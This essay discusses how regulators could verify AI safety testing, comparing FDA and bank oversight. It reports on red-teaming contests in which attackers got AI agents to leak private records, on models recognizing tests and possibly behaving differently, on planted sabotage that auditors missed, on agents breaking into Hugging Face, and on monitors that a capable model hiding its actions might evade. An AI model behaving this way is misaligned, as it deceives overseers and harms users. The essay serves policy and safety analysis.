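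One expert planted all the flaws and already knew the honest results, which probably made the sabotage harder to detect than most real misconduct. A professional auditor would also have more than 90 minutes. The 17% is still a reason to measure the detection rate of Illinois's auditors before relying on their reports, but these differences mean it isn't a forecast of that rate.

### Open contests

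An organizer can pay many people to look for real flaws instead of planting some. The security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Contestants tried to make AI agents break their rules in simulated workplaces, for example by leaking private records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Contestants repeatedly got all 22 models to break their rules.

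The organizers then made a fixed test from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario.

A fixed test becomes less useful as developers learn to defend against it. NIST found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. But when the agency's testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model, their success rate rose sharply. The old test had correctly measured an improvement but was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

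*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models had similar numbers of attackers.

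Such a contest includes a kind of positive control. The same pool of people broke other models much more often, so a lack of skill can't easily explain their low success rate against Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer hired a team to attack only its own model and the team found nothing, a regulator would have no such comparison.

The number of successes against each model also rose steadily throughout the contest. Successes should have become rarer if contestants were running out of weaknesses to exploit, so the steady rise suggests that the contest ended before they had exhausted the ways to break the models. The count doesn't show how many separate flaws remained, because many successes probably exploited the same weakness in slightly different words.

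Dziemian and colleagues gave contestants information that a criminal would often lack, so the contest's success rate does not measure how often real attacks succeed. Contestants also look for whatever earns a prize, so they would have had little reason to report GPT-4o's flattery. An open contest to extract instructions for a biological weapon could itself be dangerous.

Repeating contests with new scenarios keeps the attacks current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the second contest through August 2026. In October, Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes, its largest yet.

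### Models that recognize a test

An AI model that recognizes a test could behave differently, as bank staff could if they knew a simulated attack was coming. The model might follow its rules more carefully than usual, or take more risks because a simulation has no real consequences. Either way, the result would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked the models which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

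The models were asked directly, so these figures don't show how often a model thinks about being tested unprompted, or whether it then changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores alongside safety results so readers can see how easily a model might have recognized the test.

Some evaluators doubt test results when a model seems to recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with much of the report but questioned the "sensitivity" of the company's tests. METR was concerned that the model might have recognized the tests, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

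Developers can make tests more realistic by taking real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. But Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the earlier replies still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. Testers could instead compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, but they would find any difference only once people were using the model.

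### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could use these methods to ask for three kinds of evidence about the testers.

**Detection rates on planted flaws.** Someone other than the developer or its testers should plant the flaws, because both benefit if the flaws are easy to find. The test set should include harmless models to measure false alarms. Some flaws should be about as subtle as the smallest that would matter in practice. A team that finds all 30 of 30 planted flaws would probably miss fewer than one in ten similar ones. Results should be reported separately for each type of risk, since skill at finding flattery is weak evidence of skill at finding sabotage.

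Ideally, testers would not know when they were being checked. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, but an auditor who expects an honest record may look less carefully. A regulator could occasionally slip a flawed model into a team's normal work, as long as someone at the developer knew about it and could stop the model's release.

The main objection to planting flaws is that they may not resemble real ones. Researchers usually train planted flaws into a model, whereas real flaws often arise by accident. Testers could also become good at finding planted flaws while missing others, much as banks can prepare for a published stress test. Changing the flaws regularly would help, but producing new ones takes time and skilled staff. The regulator would need to plant harmless substitutes for the most dangerous abilities, so that a leak could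 not help anyone build a weapon.

A developer could report its testing effort, including how many people searched for flaws, for how many hours, with what access, and when they last found something new. If a team found its latest serious flaw on the last day of testing, the regulator could reasonably ask it to continue. Effort is weak evidence without a detection rate. Taylor's team spent 160 person-hours and still misclassified four of five models.

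A developer could list the serious flaws that users, researchers or its own staff found in each model after release, and explain why earlier tests missed them. This is like backtesting a bank's risk model, and it uses real flaws instead of planted ones. The evidence comes too late to protect the first users, but it can improve the tests for the next model. The regulator would also need to know how widely people used the model and who was looking for flaws, because a developer could keep its list short by discouraging people from looking.

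## Whether drug and bank oversight is a good model for AI

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed both drug-style and bank-style oversight of AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with a revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on private verifiers.

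| Bill | Main control | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Approval before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI | Binding government standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER | Outside verification, without binding federal standards | Independent verification organizations |

All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, but it is unclear what kind of AI law they will pursue, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

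### Approval before release

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined "approval regulation", in which a firm must run a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licence at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and nobody knows enough about many of the harms to estimate their probability. Some harms could spread far beyond the user, and several companies may share in building and deploying one system. But Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI rules, could overcome some of these problems.

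The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also treats the agency as a source of lessons rather than a road map. It mainly objects to enforcement after the fact. The chapter *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that such enforcement leaves the hardest work to underfunded agencies and often comes too late to repair the damage. Review before sale instead requires the company to prove its case first.

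AI Now also argues that the FDA's rules produce information as well as safer products, because they helped create a field of expertise about drugs. Its earlier memo, *FDA for AI* (2024), adds that record-keeping gives officials "legal hooks" for later enforcement. IBT's laboratory records served that purpose when investigators examined its rat studies.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Its results would have helped the Energy secretary develop a permanent evaluation framework, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The MONITOR Act would introduce approval without first running such a programme.

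Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. No statute requires approval, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A law could at least require officials to tell a developer what was wrong, as the FDA does when it turns down a drug.

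### Examiners inside the company

The bank-style proposals are based on a different concern, that a finished model is only part of the danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline with no named author, appeared in November. It is not a bill. Under the plan, federal agencies would first define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and choose safeguards for each. They would publish the levels within six months.

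A team of federal examiners at each leading developer would then check the safeguards while models were in development. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models but would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. The plan does not explain what they could do if a developer ignored the examiners' findings, and the penalties it describes are for AI in military and intelligence work.

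In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a weaker proposal, under which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of internal risk teams and could publish their findings with limited redactions. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar at the University of Wyoming, objected that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or close. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. If the company also chose them and controlled what they saw, Hill said, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

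Embedded evaluators could find things that outsiders miss, even without a veto. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, while much of the risk depends on how developers use the models internally. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. It wants developers to begin now, without waiting for a law.

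Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American brokers. Most brokerage firms have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version that companies could leave would lack FINRA's main source of power.

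### Disclosure now, stricter rules later

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* defends California's disclosure law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. The report describes an approach in which public bodies check what companies disclose, and it presents the law as a first step, to be followed by other policies.

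The approach depends on companies making serious promises and keeping them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Outsiders also lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Demand for verification may therefore grow faster than the methods for doing it.

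Disclosure laws may also owe their success to politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's law is therefore a realistic starting point, but its passage is weak evidence that disclosure protects people better than approval would.

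### The case against mandates

Opponents of approval often cite the FDA's record. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quotes two scholars who warned in 2007 that a "fearful regulator" slows every stage of development and demands unnecessary tests to avoid blame. It adds that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as a decade ago.

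The FDA does have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public hears about patients harmed by an approved drug but rarely about those who might have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. The approval figures are weaker evidence of excessive caution. They could reflect a shortage of promising drugs, and most of a drug's development time goes into research and trials, not the FDA's review.

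Hill warned that constant oversight can favour large companies that can afford it and make it harder for smaller rivals to enter the market. A rule that applies only to the biggest developers reduces this problem, though a fast-growing company might avoid crossing the threshold.

Another objection is that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China, as the White House has warned, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. China makes companies test and register public chatbots before launch, so mandatory testing has not stopped its developers from competing. But China's test, a quota of questions, takes much less effort than months of expert attacks, and a long American review could still give a foreign developer time to catch up.

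Some critics accept federal rules but want them to replace state ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single national statute because differing rules are costly and confusing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked instead for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Either approach could include compulsory testing.

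The objection that AI testing methods are immature is harder to answer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. If auditors miss most planted flaws, as they did in the sabotage experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, a government licence could give people false confidence.

Without a mandate, however, developers still rely on the same weak tests to decide whether to release a model, so the disagreement is about who should bear the uncertainty. Drug law puts it on the sponsor. If AI law put it on the developer while the tests remained poor, regulators would either block many harmless models or approve dangerous ones on weak evidence. Some developers favour gradual change. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions for testing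 models before deployment, with rules that tighten as the models become more capable.

### A model has no fixed recipe or label

A drug keeps the same active ingredient, and its label states what it is for. AI systems have no such fixed composition, but regulators could partly make up for this by licensing one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards, and requiring new permission for any major change. The FDA similarly requires approval for major changes to how a drug is manufactured. It also lets makers of AI-based medical devices seek advance permission for planned updates.

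*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Approval can therefore work for AI, at least when the software has a narrow job such as spotting tumours on a scan.

The lack of a label limiting a model to approved uses is a bigger problem. Approving a model for programming would not stop someone from asking it about pathogens, and no doctor controls who uses it or for what. A regulator could instead approve models against a list of dangers, such as the hazard levels in the November outline. But a drug reviewer weighs harms against benefits for particular patients, and an official who considered only dangers would have little reason to approve any model, which is what critics of the FDA fear.

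The moment of release also matters less for AI than for drugs. An unsold drug can't hurt anyone outside a trial, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The FDA's 30-day review before the first human trial is therefore a better comparison than its review before sale. The SAFE AI Act would apply this idea by having models tested before developers use them internally. ARI imagines a scenario in which a developer notifies the government 45 days before internal use, when the government's resident examiners have already known about the model for months.

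### Nobody can run a trial of terrorists

Drug trials count injuries among people similar to those who will later take the drug. A trial of an AI model can't recruit people who want to start an epidemic, but if just one of a model's millions of users succeeded in starting one, it could kill more people than a bad drug does. Passing a trial with a thousand ordinary users would reveal almost nothing about this risk.

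Researchers can use a controlled trial to measure one step towards the harm. They could ask two groups of novices to do a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as making a pathogen, and give only one group the model. Suppose 20% would succeed without it and 40% with it. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be much smaller than a typical phase 3 drug trial.

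Even with that result, a regulator would have to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail at a later step and how much damage the rest would do. This is the deep uncertainty that worried Carpenter and Ezell. If a developer had to prove that a catastrophe was less likely than one in a million, no test could satisfy the rule, and it would amount to a ban. Regulators could instead require good evidence that a model gives little practical help with specified dangerous tasks, from testers who have shown that they can detect such help. A developer can meet that standard, but officials would still have to decide how much help is too much.

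Consent is another difference. A patient accepts a drug's risks in return for its possible benefits, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. That is a reason to set a stricter limit for AI than drug law would for the same number of deaths.

### What an AI company could count every day

Banks find out each day whether their trading losses exceeded their risk model's estimate. AI developers have no such daily check on catastrophic risk, but they can measure whether their everyday controls work.

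Suppose a developer says its monitoring software misses at most 1% of forbidden actions by the AI agents it uses internally. Each month, examiners could plant 1,000 harmless examples of such actions and count how many the software missed. If the true rate were 1%, it would miss about ten on average. The chance of it missing 25 or more would be below one in 10,000, so that result would be strong evidence against the developer's claim. GovAI's proposal covers the right places for such checks, including how agents are monitored and the limits on what they can do.

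Examiners could also increase penalties gradually, as bank capital rules do. They might restrict the agents' internet access after a few too many misses, and order the developer to stop using the agents after many more. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting officials limit how quickly a developer increases its models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work.

The weakness is that frequent small failures may be little help in predicting rare large ones. An AI monitor that catches clumsy rule-breaking could miss a capable model that hides what it is doing, just as a bank model can do well until a crisis. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, told CNBC that a major risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never trigger.

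A bank's capital can absorb the loss when its model is wrong, but shareholders' money cannot undo a pandemic. Hill also pointed out that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and are often accused of being too close to the banks. Daily checks are therefore better suited to keeping known safeguards working than to deciding whether a powerful new model should exist.

### Fast models and scarce experts

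An AI developer may replace its model in the time the FDA takes to review a new drug. An AI review would therefore have to be much shorter and begin before the model was finished. Resident examiners make this easier because they already know the company's systems. Drug law's open-ended requirement to use "all methods reasonably applicable" would also suit this pace.

Legislation may be too slow. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Congress could shorten it by starting with reporting and access requirements, which do not depend on finished test methods.

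The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them, so regulators may not know what to ask. A speaker on Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* replied that the approval process itself helps regulators catch up, because it gives them valuable information before a risk spreads. The speaker added that the FDA built its expertise through repeated contact with drug companies during approval. The argument is persuasive over decades, but AI officials would have to make important decisions while they were still learning.

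They would also have to keep their staff. According to Carnegie's report, one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another now works for a California emergency agency, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they do not make the report unreliable. For a year after leaving the government, many senior US bank examiners cannot take a job with a bank they examined. An AI law could copy that rule, though it might also have to offer higher pay to attract people who could otherwise go straight to a developer.

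Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to share its assumptions. ARI's scenario deals with this by adding a second team from a national laboratory. The team's members specialize in one kind of risk and test for it at every leading developer, so they can notice when one company's results look unusual. This would need more experts, but each could serve several companies.

Government examiners also need independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had recently asked staff at CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre for AI standards, to report informally to a White House office. An administration might want a quick approval because it is eager for a national champion, or a refusal because it is in a dispute with the developer. Congress could reduce political pressure by requiring written reasons for every decision and allowing appeals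 in court. It could also fund the regulator without a yearly budget vote, a protection that OFHEO lacked when it supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.
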